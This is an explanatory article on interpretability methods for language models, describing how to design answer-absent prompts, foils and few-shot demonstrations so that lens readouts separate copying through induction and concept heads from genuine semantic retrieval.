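# Prompt designs that keep the answer word out of the context, to separate meaning from copying in language models

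## Two ways a model can arrive at an answer word, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary and outputs one that scores highly. When the output correctly answers a question, the model may have derived the word from the meaning of the prompt and knowledge acquired in training, or it may have copied the word from the prompt. To tell which happened, experimenters design prompts in which copying cannot produce the answer, mainly by leaving the answer word out. Researchers who look for words in the middle of a model's computation need the same precaution, because a word they find there could just as easily have been carried over from the prompt.

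The prompt "The animal that spins webs is the spider. The animal that spins webs is the" should be completed with "spider", and so should the same prompt without its first sentence. A person who knew no English could complete the longer prompt by finding the earlier run of identical words and copying the word that followed, and could do so just as easily if nonsense replaced "spins webs". A correct answer to the longer prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model holds the fact. It doesn't prove that the model copied, either, since a model can copy and recall at the same time and the output looks the same. The shorter prompt doesn't contain the answer, so if a model completes it correctly, the word came from the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

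The *target* is the word whose presence an experimenter measures. An *echo* occurs when a word's score rises because the word appeared earlier in the prompt. *Semantic retrieval* means arriving at a word through the meaning of the prompt and stored knowledge, without copying it from the prompt. The target doesn't have to be the final answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model presumably has to identify the spider from the description and then retrieve its number of legs, eight. An experimenter may want to know whether "spider" appeared in the model's internal processing, even though the word is in neither the prompt nor the output.

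### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020) explains in *interpreting GPT*. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and the vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Researchers call the vector at a given token position the residual stream, because each layer leaves it in place and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

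$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step.

The attention term comes from several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each one before it, and brings over some of the information they contain. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and much of the model's recall of stored facts seems to happen there. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

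A word early in the prompt can therefore influence a later position only through attention. Attention also carries retrieved facts, so its use is not in itself a sign of copying. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses to a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The MLPs retrieve both basketball and Chicago at the token "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. Attention later carries the relevant item to the end of the prompt. So "basketball" can be in the residual stream because of the name alone, regardless of the question that follows.

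### Three lenses and what a high rank means

The residual stream in a middle layer is a list of numbers with no words in it. A lens translates it into word scores, and a *lens readout* is the ranked list that comes out. The oldest of these instruments, nostalgebraist's logit lens, applies the model's own last step ahead of time:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

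Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before unembedding. A high rank means the model would favour this word if the remaining layers added nothing. The formula assumes that a concept already has the same direction as at the output, which is reasonable in late layers but much less so in early ones. A low rank in an early layer may therefore mean only that the lens failed to detect the word.

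High ranks can mislead too. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens systematically puts more probability on certain vocabulary items than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two models from one family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. With a bias that large, a word can rank high in the logit lens regardless of the prompt.

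Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the readout comes as close as possible to the model's final output. The bias falls sharply, but a high rank now means that the state at this layer suffices to predict the word as the eventual output. This is a drawback for an experimenter looking for "spider" on the way to "8", because training rewards the tuned lens for showing "8" early. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. Nanda's commentary suggests that this happens because a fitted regression picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept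 by the last layer, including things the model has yet to compute.

Gurnee and colleagues, the Anthropic team whose paper drew those responses, built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to avoid this. For each layer they work out how a tiny change in the residual stream at position $t$ would shift the final-layer stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. They then average the result over positions and over a thousand prompts:

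$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. A high rank in the J-lens means that, on average over many unrelated contexts, a state like this one makes the model more likely to produce the word now or later. The rank does not predict the next token or establish that later layers use the word on this particular prompt. Barez and colleagues apply this last caution to all three lenses, because a readout shows what someone can decode from a state but not whether the model goes on to use it.

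*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before the readout shifted to "legs" and "claws".

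The J-lens gives noisy readouts in roughly the first third of a model, and in the last few layers its readouts become predictions of the next token. *U-Space* (2026) fixes the layer in advance, reading every model at two-thirds of its depth, for instance layer 40 of 60. It also tests the R-Lens, a later variant that reads early layers more cleanly. All these tools score single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to spell may be missing from the list or appear as an ambiguous fragment. Nanda expects both misses and many false positives from the J-lens. He and two junior researchers tried to repeat the Anthropic results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They succeeded for the multilingual prompts but failed for poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker.

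Two results from Gurnee and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether the J-lens readout merely repeats words from the prompt. In one experiment, they asked Claude models to concentrate on a concept while copying out an unrelated sentence. The concept almost never reached the top of the readout without the instruction and often did with it, but merely mentioning the concept could prime it almost as strongly as the instruction to concentrate on it. In another experiment, the prompt named two strategies, repeating a choice and switching it, and only the one that suited the situation stood out in the readout. The J-lens evidently does more than list the words of the prompt, but a word can still appear in the readout because it was in the prompt, and the readout doesn't distinguish those cases.

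### How a model copies: the induction head

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It completes the pattern A B … A with B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". The longer spider prompt has the same structure, with "the" as A and "spider" as B, and the mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

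1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "spider" now carries a trace of "the".
2. At the end of the prompt, where the current token is again "the", a head in a later layer matches that token against these traces. Its attention lands on "spider".
3. The same head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, and "spider" becomes a more likely continuation.

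Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the sequence is random, the definition doesn't depend on meaning. Such a head would promote "spider" equally well if the sentence were false.

It is less clear how much of a large model's behaviour depends on such heads. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and more than 50,000 removals of single heads, and they call their evidence causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds causal evidence from larger, widely used models. The researchers removed the 1% and then the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, and concluded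 that these heads are essential for learning a task from examples in the prompt. They also found that the matching is "fuzzy", meaning that the earlier A and B need only resemble the current ones.

Fuzzy matching makes copying harder to rule out, because a prompt can trigger it without an exact repetition. A related effect, contextual entrainment, adds to the problem, because models raise the score of any word already seen in the context, even a random one. So does concept-level copying, in which a model carries forward the meaning of an earlier word and expresses it in another form, such as a translation.

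### When the instrument itself echoes

Reading a model with the logit lens can also produce an echo. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the *input* token at the position being read, in more than half the layers. The update formula suggests why this can happen. The residual stream starts as the vector for the current token and every layer only adds to it, so part of what the unembedding matrix reads in a middle layer may still be that starting vector. But in GPT-2, nostalgebraist had seen early layers that "almost never look like the input".

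Newer lenses have mostly fixed this problem. The tuned lens corrects for the drift between layers that made logit lens readouts unreliable, and the J-lens makes its own correction without training the readout to match the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites the logit lens's failure on BLOOM and OPT as a reason to move beyond it. But a better lens removes only the part of the echo that the lens itself causes. If an induction head has copied "spider" into the residual stream, an accurate lens should still show "spider".

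### Depth is a poor test for copying

The layer at which the answer arrives might help distinguish copying from retrieval. An early forum study of GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, found some evidence for this using causal tracing. This method adds noise to a key word of the prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the undisturbed internal states one at a time to see which restorations bring the answer back. On "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", noise on "Eiffel" cut the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1. Across about forty prompts, the information moved from the key word to the end of the prompt at around layers 10 to 15 when the model reproduced a familiar string, and at around layer 30 when it recalled a fact such as the capital of Wales. For stock English phrases like "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", the information moved at roughly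 layers 15 to 22.

The study is small and covers one old model. Its fact prompts tended to put more tokens between the key word and the end, and they were harder for the model. The author checked a few examples and saw little effect from distance, but could not rule out difficulty, and did not attribute the gap to meaning on this evidence alone. A more basic limit is that the study compares recalled facts with phrases memorised from training data, so it does not test copying from the prompt. The word "encyclopedia", for example, does not occur in the prompt that elicits it. When GPT-2 did have to copy a word from its prompt, in a test by nostalgebraist with the word "plasma", the logit lens showed the word only in the very last layers, so late appearance is not a reliable sign of retrieval.

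We must therefore use the prompts to separate meaning from copying, and a set of four prompts shows what to measure. Let $S$ be the score of the target word "spider", either a logit or a lens score.

| | "spider" absent from the prompt | "spider" present in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning points to the spider | $S_{10}$: "The animal that spins webs is the" | $S_{11}$: "Spider. The animal that spins webs is the" |
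| Meaning points elsewhere | $S_{00}$: "The animal that gives wool is the" | $S_{01}$: "Spider. The animal that gives wool is the" |

The difference $S_{01} - S_{00}$ is echo, since only the presence of the word has changed. A high $S_{11}$ mixes echo with retrieval, and subtracting the echo afterwards is risky because the two effects may not be additive. Once copying has pushed a word near the top, meaning can raise it only a little further. $S_{10}$ alone is not enough either, because it includes whatever score "spider" gets on any prompt of this form. The controls are meant to isolate $S_{10} - S_{00}$, the part of the target's score that depends on the meaning of the prompt and not on the target's presence in it.

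## Choosing the answer word and checking that the prompt does not contain it

To measure $S_{10}$, the score of a target that the prompt lacks, an experimenter has to check that the target is absent. A quick search for "spider" is not enough, because the tokens the model receives may include a plural, a fragment that also begins "spider", or an overlooked system message. Some words are much easier to keep out than others, so the first step is to choose the word.

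### The target and its foils

A prompt should have one clear correct answer. "The animal that gives wool is the" works as a control for "spider", but it would be a poor test of "sheep", because "goat" and "alpaca" also fit and take some of the probability. The model also has to be able to answer the prompt. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, had a 0% success rate on fill-in-the-blank questions in Estonian. If a lens doesn't show the target word on prompts like these, the model may be unable to answer them. It is best to run every prompt without a lens first, drop the ones the model gets wrong, and report how many were dropped.

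A single-token answer word is preferable because lenses score individual tokens, so the word's score can be read directly from the lens output. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another, so the check has to use the tokenizer of the model under study. It also has to include the leading space, because most vocabularies have separate entries for " spider" and "spider", and after "is the" a model will produce the one with the space.

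A *foil* is a wrong word that resembles the target in category, frequency and token length, and is also absent from the prompt. Foils are necessary because a lens can be biased towards a word whatever the prompt, as Belrose and colleagues found for the logit lens. For "spider", the foils might be "beetle", "lizard" and "rabbit". "Fly" is a useful addition because it is associated with webs but is not the answer. If "fly" scores as high as "spider", the readout reflects an association with "webs" and is weak evidence that the model answered the question.

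Prompts in pairs make better use of foils. Let prompts $p$ and $q$ have the answers $a$ and $b$, so that each answer is the foil for the other:

$$D = [S_a(p) - S_b(p)] - [S_a(q) - S_b(q)]$$

If the lens adds a fixed bonus to $a$ on every prompt, the bonus appears in both brackets and cancels. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) built 1,200 such pairs in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. The two prompts in each pair concern the same property of different things, so the format and question stay the same while the concept changes.

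### The absence check

The check runs on the whole token sequence, including the parts that the experimenter didn't write.

1. Build the input exactly as the model will receive it, with the chat template, the system text and any *demonstrations* (worked input-output examples that come before the query). Tokenize it and keep the token IDs up to the position of the measurement. If the model has already generated text before that position, include it.
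2. List the target's written forms: lower case, capitalised and all capitals, with and without a leading space, plurals and other inflections, derived words, spelling variants, and look-alike cognates in any language that the prompt or the readout might use.
3. Turn the token IDs back into text and search it for each form, ignoring case and word boundaries. This finds "spider" inside "spiderweb". It also finds "ant" inside "restaurant", so a person has to look at the hits.
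4. List every vocabulary token that the score will count, and search the input for those IDs.
5. Read the prompt for words that name the same thing in another way, such as synonyms, aliases and translations, and for opposites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each foil. Then reword the prompt, drop the item, or keep it with a note of what it failed.

The token search in step 4 matters most when a word has several possible spellings in tokens. Wendler and colleagues score a word $w$ by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin it:

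$$P(w) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{Start}(w)} P(t)$$

For "flower", the set $\mathrm{Start}(w)$ includes "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. For the Chinese "花" ("flower"), it includes the character itself and the first byte of its computer encoding. A prompt passes if none of its tokens is in $\mathrm{Start}(w)$. This broad set avoids missing the word, but it also includes tokens that begin many other words. The token "f" begins thousands of English words, and the first byte of "花" begins about four thousand characters. If this is too strict, an experimenter can leave the very short tokens out of both the check and the score, since the check should cover exactly the tokens that the score counts.

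Cognates can also cause trouble at the first token. "Fleur" and "flower" both begin with "fl". If the tokenizer splits "fleur" so that "fl" is one of the pieces, a model that copies this piece will appear to be producing "flower". Wendler and colleagues guarded against a related problem by dropping words that shared a first token with their English equivalents, such as French "photographier" and English "photograph". Other words are identical in two languages, like "water" in English and Dutch. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) point out in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that nobody can tell from a readout which language such a word belongs to, and they marked these words separately in their results. Removing them is safer in an experiment on copying.

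Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a chat model represents "spider" internally before it answers "8". The draft system text is "You are a guide in the insect and spider house. Reply with a number." The user's message is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The text search finds "spider" in the system text, so the experimenter changes it to "You are a guide in a zoo. Reply with a number." The user's message contains no form of "spider", but whether it passes the token search depends on the tokenizer. It passes if "spins" is a single token, and fails if the tokenizer splits the word into "sp" and "ins" and the score counts "sp" as a possible start of "spider". "Spins" is also related to "Spinne", the German word for spider, which might show up in a multilingual model's readout. Replacing "spins" with "builds" solves both problems.

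The chat template also needs checking, because some templates insert the current date, which can put "8" into the prompt on the eighth of the month. This doesn't affect measurements of "spider", but anyone who also measures the final answer should set a fixed date without an "8". Templates may also add control tokens after the user's message, so the input no longer ends where the question does. For this reason, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, took their measurements at the end of the task text.

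Gong and colleagues describe one of the more careful checks in print. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write the prompts and told it not to use the concept's name, an alias, or any part of the name that would give it away. Automatic filters removed explicit mentions of the concept or the answer, and a case-insensitive search found that no prompt contained the full name of its concept. But this search is weaker than the check above, because with "black hole" as the target, it would pass a prompt that contained "black", the token that a lens would show.

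### Three strengths of absence

A prompt can pass some of these steps and fail others, which gives three strengths of absence. *Token absence* means that the input has none of the tokens that the score counts. A prompt with "Spiders" in it can satisfy this for the target " spider", even though it contains a form of the word. *Form absence* means that the input has no listed spelling, inflection or look-alike of the target, and a prompt that meets this condition is an *answer-absent prompt*. *Concept absence* means that the input does not name the same thing in any language or by any other name, and only describes it.

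A prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur" has token absence and form absence for "花", since nothing in the prompt resembles the character. It does not have concept absence, because "fleur" means "flower". Form absence is enough to show that a model knows the Chinese for "fleur", because the model can't have copied "花" from the prompt. A claim that the model worked out from clues that the subject was a flower would also require concept absence, so this prompt provides no evidence for it.

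Concept absence is also the hardest to check, because a program can search for tokens and strings, but someone has to judge whether a phrase amounts to naming the answer. For example, a dictionary definition doesn't name the thing it defines, but it leaves the model very little to work out.

### Copying a meaning without copying the word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy at the level of concepts. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described copy one token at a time, so they can't turn "fleur" into "花".

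To find the new heads, Feucht and colleagues took a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), and placed it after a run of random tokens. They then repeated the run, followed by the word's first token. They took each head's output from just before the repeated word and inserted it into a second prompt whose first half consisted of different random tokens. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token, one step later. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w", so a head that raises "ax" in advance is probably carrying the whole word. These heads tended to attend to the end of a word, where models usually store its meaning, whereas token induction heads attended to the next token to copy.

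Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group of heads by replacing their outputs with average values. They tested each model on a list of ten words followed by a second list that repeated the words, translated them, or gave synonyms or antonyms. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it failed at copying nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words with either group disabled, presumably because the other group was enough. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear without the token heads. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, which most experimenters choose as targets. The researchers had excluded word pairs that shared a first token, so shared spelling does not explain the translation results.

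With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. In another test, the researchers took the output of the concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt for a different word in Chinese. The model gave the Chinese for "child", which showed that the heads had carried a meaning not tied to any one language.

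Checking that the answer's tokens and form are absent from the prompt therefore can't rule out this kind of copying. When a model translates "fleur" to "花", a concept head can copy the meaning of "fleur" to the end of the prompt, where the model only has to express it in Chinese. Step 5 includes opposites because of the antonym result. A prompt containing "hot" may supply most of what a model needs to produce "cold".

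Names raise the same problem. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with 100 names in five prompt templates. In one template, the speaker says that Orwell is a friend and asks for the friend's name. The researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but let the final position attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then identified the person but gave a different name from the one in the prompt, such as "George" for "Orwell".

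In two of the templates, the model also gave many answers that were simply wrong. When asked which item in a list was a person, for example, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In these templates the final position had begun to attend less to the name, and when the researchers restored that attention, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again. The surrounding words seem mostly to guide attention to the name rather than store the name itself. When only the final position could not attend to the name, the model almost always failed, although a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", sometimes preserved enough information to recover the name.

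These results come from one fairly small, artificially damaged model, so the proportions may not hold for others. But they show that a model can identify the right person without giving the expected name, and the Orwell prompt would have passed a search for "George". He and colleagues report exact names and other correct names separately, which is good practice when targets have aliases. The distinction is partly a convention, since they count "J. R. R. Tolkien" as an inexact answer for "Tolkien" even though it contains the name.

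### Repeating, translating and inferring the same word

Wendler and colleagues measured the same words in prompts that excluded the answer more or less strictly, although this comparison was not their purpose. They wanted to know whether Llama-2, whose training text was almost 90% English, uses English as an intermediate step when it works in other languages. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, in every layer of the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

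They used three types of prompt. In the repetition task, four lines each show a Chinese word twice, and a fifth line gives a new word for the model to repeat. The translation task has the same layout, but the first word in each line is French, German or Russian. The cloze task is a fill-in-the-blank test that describes the target word without naming it, for instance as something that "is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens". GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the researchers had them translated. Two solved examples come before each cloze sentence.

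To choose the answer words, the researchers searched Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary for Chinese words that were single tokens and had a single-token English translation. They used 139, mostly nouns. They then translated these into other languages and removed the translations that shared a first token with the English word, which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Most of the German and Russian words needed several tokens, and only 13% of the Russian ones were single tokens.

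The prompts have different strengths of absence depending on which word is the target, "花" or "flower":

| Task | "花" as the target | "flower" as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Chinese to Chinese | Present | Form absence |
| Translation, French to Chinese | Form absence | Form absence, apart from a possible shared "fl" |
| Cloze, in Chinese | Concept absence | Concept absence |

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it, and rose steeply in the last five layers. In the largest model's translations into Chinese, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71 to layer 80. In the repetition task, where the model could copy the Chinese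 word, its probability rose alongside that of the English one. With German, French and Russian words, English still came first in the repetition task, but by a smaller margin.

The cloze result is the strongest evidence here against copying. The prompt contains no word for "flower" in any language, so "flower" in the middle layers can't be a copy. A fixed bias of the lens can't explain it either, since the favoured word changes with the prompt. The translation result is weaker evidence because a concept head could have carried forward the meaning of "fleur", which the lens would show as the nearest English word. The possible overlap between "fleur" and "flower" is a smaller worry, because the pattern also held for translation from Russian, which has a different alphabet.

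It is less clear why "flower" appears when the task is only to repeat "花". Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need to identify the task as copying, and that it does so in a concept space closer to English. The findings of Feucht and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which both copying routes run at once, the concept route producing the English word and the token route copying the Chinese one. Testing this would require disabling each group of heads on the repetition prompts.

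### A sharp signal may be a copied one

Bayazit and colleagues ran copy, cloze and translation prompts on Llama-2 and newer models. Copy prompts gave higher and sharper probabilities in the late layers. Cloze prompts gave lower peaks, with more languages competing, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere. The researchers expected this, since a copy prompt already contains the word, while a cloze prompt requires the model to find the concept and then express it in the right language. Because copying tends to produce the cleanest peaks, a clean, high peak is not by itself strong evidence that a model has worked something out. Experimenters who compare two tasks should check that both exclude the answer word equally strictly before attributing a difference to meaning.

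The study also compared several ways of identifying the language of a model's internal states. On open-ended questions, the logit lens assigned a lot of probability to English. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, possibly because its training pulls the readout towards the final output. A third method, which did not use the vocabulary, modelled each language's typical internal states as a cluster and matched new states to the cluster they resembled. It found less English than the logit lens and often identified a different dominant language. In the two model families with public training checkpoints, agreement was low throughout training. Nobody can observe a latent language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which method is right.

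A probe can favor English words even when the prompt contains no English, so keeping the answer word out of the prompt doesn't solve this problem. Comparing the answer word with foils in the same language helps. If "flower" outranks "tree" and "stone" on the flower prompt, the probe has identified the concept, regardless of any general preference for English. This result supports a claim about that word in that layer, but not the broader claim that the model thinks in English.

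Wendler and colleagues dropped words whose English and foreign forms start with the same token, but Bayazit and colleagues kept them. That shared token counts towards both languages, so what looks like an English signal may be the start of the foreign word.

When a model writes free text, the check must be repeated at every position, because the model's earlier output becomes part of the context. Schut and colleagues let four models write sentences and looked for the English equivalent of each word in the logit lens. For Mandarin, they found it for 41% of the words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B, mostly for words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs. Mandarin text shares hardly any spellings with English, so the models are unlikely to be copying English tokens. But a model writing about a lake may have mentioned it a sentence earlier, in which case the concept is already in the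 context when the English word "lake" appears in the logit lens.

### Targets of several tokens

Many concepts don't fit in one token. The usual solution is to score only the first token. This is easy, but different words and phrases can share a first token, as "black hole", "black coffee" and "blackmail" can. A short or common first token is also more likely to be in the prompt already, so the model is more likely to have copied it.

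Gong and colleagues compared two ways of ranking a concept against the full vocabulary, by its first token and by a representation of the whole concept. They used concepts that a model had itself proposed from the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct concept was in the top ten on 63.5% of prompts with the first token and 98.3% with the whole concept. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 39.5% and 88.2%.

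The Concept Lens method first takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as the J-lens, and has the model complete each one into a full concept with the original prompt in context. It then places each candidate in a fixed, unrelated text, records the internal state that the candidate produces there, and compares that state with the one under study. It ranks the candidates and the ordinary vocabulary tokens together in one list.

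Across five models and 2,400 prompts, the correct concept reached the top ten in at least one of the middle layers on 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-Lens, compared with 21.7% for a rival method that uses a fixed list of concepts. Most failures came from the first stage, which proposes candidate concepts. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates by hand, the J-lens version ranked it in the top ten on 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model. A concept may therefore be missing from the list only because the method never proposed it.

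The first stage also creates a problem for studying copying or retrieval, because the model rereads the prompt while it proposes candidates. Given the prompt and the right first token, models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so a correct candidate may show only that the model can solve the prompt on a second reading. Qwen3.6-27B proposed the target more often without a clue from the R-Lens (61.7% of prompts) than with one (43.0%). Evidence about the internal state therefore has to come from the second stage. Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on that state by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting the state from the partner prompt. In Qwen3.6-27B, the correct concept then reached the top ten only 3.6% of the time, down from 68.9%, so the ranking does depend on the state.

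For targets like these, the best foil is a concept that shares the first token, such as "black coffee" for "black hole", because a score based on the first token can't distinguish the two. Gong and colleagues had 37 such pairs. Concept Lens scored the right concept higher on both prompts for between 19 and 26 of them, depending on the model, so a whole-concept readout still needs to be tested with these foils.

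## Keeping the answer out of the few-shot examples

Many experiments use few-shot prompts, which put several demonstrations before the query. "France: Paris. Egypt: Cairo. Japan:" tells a model to answer with a capital without ever using the word. Demonstrations are also where a target is most likely to slip into the prompt. Their answers are the same kind of word as the target and come at the same place in the line, so an induction head can easily pick one up. The experimenter therefore has to choose the demonstrations separately for each query:

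1. Take the pool of possible demonstrations and remove every item whose answer is the target or one of its listed forms. Remove the items whose answers are foils as well.
2. Draw the demonstrations at random from the remaining items and put them in random order.
3. Assemble the whole prompt and rerun the absence check, on the inputs of the demonstrations as well as their answers.
4. If a demonstration fails, replace it and check again.

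Suppose the task is to name a country's continent and the query is Peru. The demonstration "South Africa: Africa" is correct but best left out, because its input contains "South", which is probably the first token of the target "South America". A model could also get "Africa" by copying the second half of the country's name, so the example demonstrates copying as much as geography.

### Random demonstrations often contain the answer

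If an experimenter draws demonstrations at random and excludes only the query itself, the target will often be among their answers. When a fraction $p$ of the items has the target as its answer, the chance that at least one of $k$ demonstrations shows it is

$$P(\text{target shown}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If five demonstrations are sampled at random and the answer is one of six equally common continents, the chance that the query's answer appears in at least one demonstration is $1 - (5/6)^5$, or about 60%. With two equally common labels, it is about 97%. Random sampling does little harm when the answers are capitals, because they rarely repeat.

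Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, measured the effect on 34 tasks with five demonstrations each. The tasks were supposed to require answers that are not in the prompt, but some have so few possible answers that the demonstrations often included the right one. They therefore ran every task twice, once with random demonstrations and once with demonstrations whose answers all differed from the target. They trained two billion-parameter models to compare, one of them in the ordinary way. For the other, they ignored the training loss on any token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching token, which made it much worse at repeating random sequences.

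| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary model, random | Ordinary model, target withheld | Copy-suppressed model, random | Copy-suppressed model, target withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Person to sport | 23.3 | 10.1 | 28.6 | 42.8 |
| Person to instrument | 23.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| News topic | 32.7 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
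| Sentiment | 64.6 | 2.7 | 17.4 | 36.8 |

Across all 34 tasks, withholding the target lowered the ordinary model's average from 20.6% to 15.1% and raised the copy-suppressed model's from 19.5% to 22.1%. Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of the ordinary model's accuracy came from copying. The table supports this, since the losses are in tasks with few possible answers, while capitals and past tenses are unaffected. But the size of the drop doesn't measure copying alone. Withholding the target "positive" leaves five demonstrations that all have the answer "negative". A score of 2.7% is far below guessing, so the model was probably following the demonstrations, and the score is weak evidence about whether it could recognise a positive review.

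### Withholding can give the answer away

The copy-suppressed model did better on sentiment when the target was missing from the examples. This may be because a model that avoids repeating words will tend to answer "positive" after five examples labelled "negative", whatever the review says. If so, withholding the target lets a model do well by *elimination*, or ruling out the answers already shown.

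The continent task can have the same problem. If the demonstrations show five of the six continents and the sixth is always correct, a model can get every answer right without reading the query. In general, if there are $N$ possible answers and the demonstrations show $d$ different ones, guessing among the rest gives an accuracy of $1/(N-d)$, which is the baseline to compare against instead of $1/N$.

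Statisticians face a similar leak when they hold out one item from a dataset and train on the rest. Removing a positive item slightly lowers the share of positives in the remainder, so that share reveals the missing label. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes a predictor that ignored the data and predicted the opposite of the remaining average. It ranked the held-out items perfectly on random data, where there was nothing to learn. Logistic regression, which tends to predict values near the average, scored 0.23 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The same leak can raise or lower a score, depending on whether a predictor goes against the labels it has seen or follows them. The two models in the sentiment test may differ in the same way.

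It is unclear how much language models use elimination. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three base models of three to four billion parameters as they sorted sentences into classes with arbitrary labels. They found about two dozen attention heads that lower the score of the most recently shown label. Such heads could favour an answer missing from the examples. By contrast, *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) reports that small models trained on speech to children keep track of things by repeating earlier words, and do not show mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to attach a new word to an object that has no name yet. Since a model might do either, it is safer to design the prompts so that elimination doesn't help.

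The simplest remedy is to use a task with many possible answers. With 190 capitals and five demonstrations, eliminating the demonstrated answers improves the odds of a random guess only from 1 in 190 to 1 in 185.

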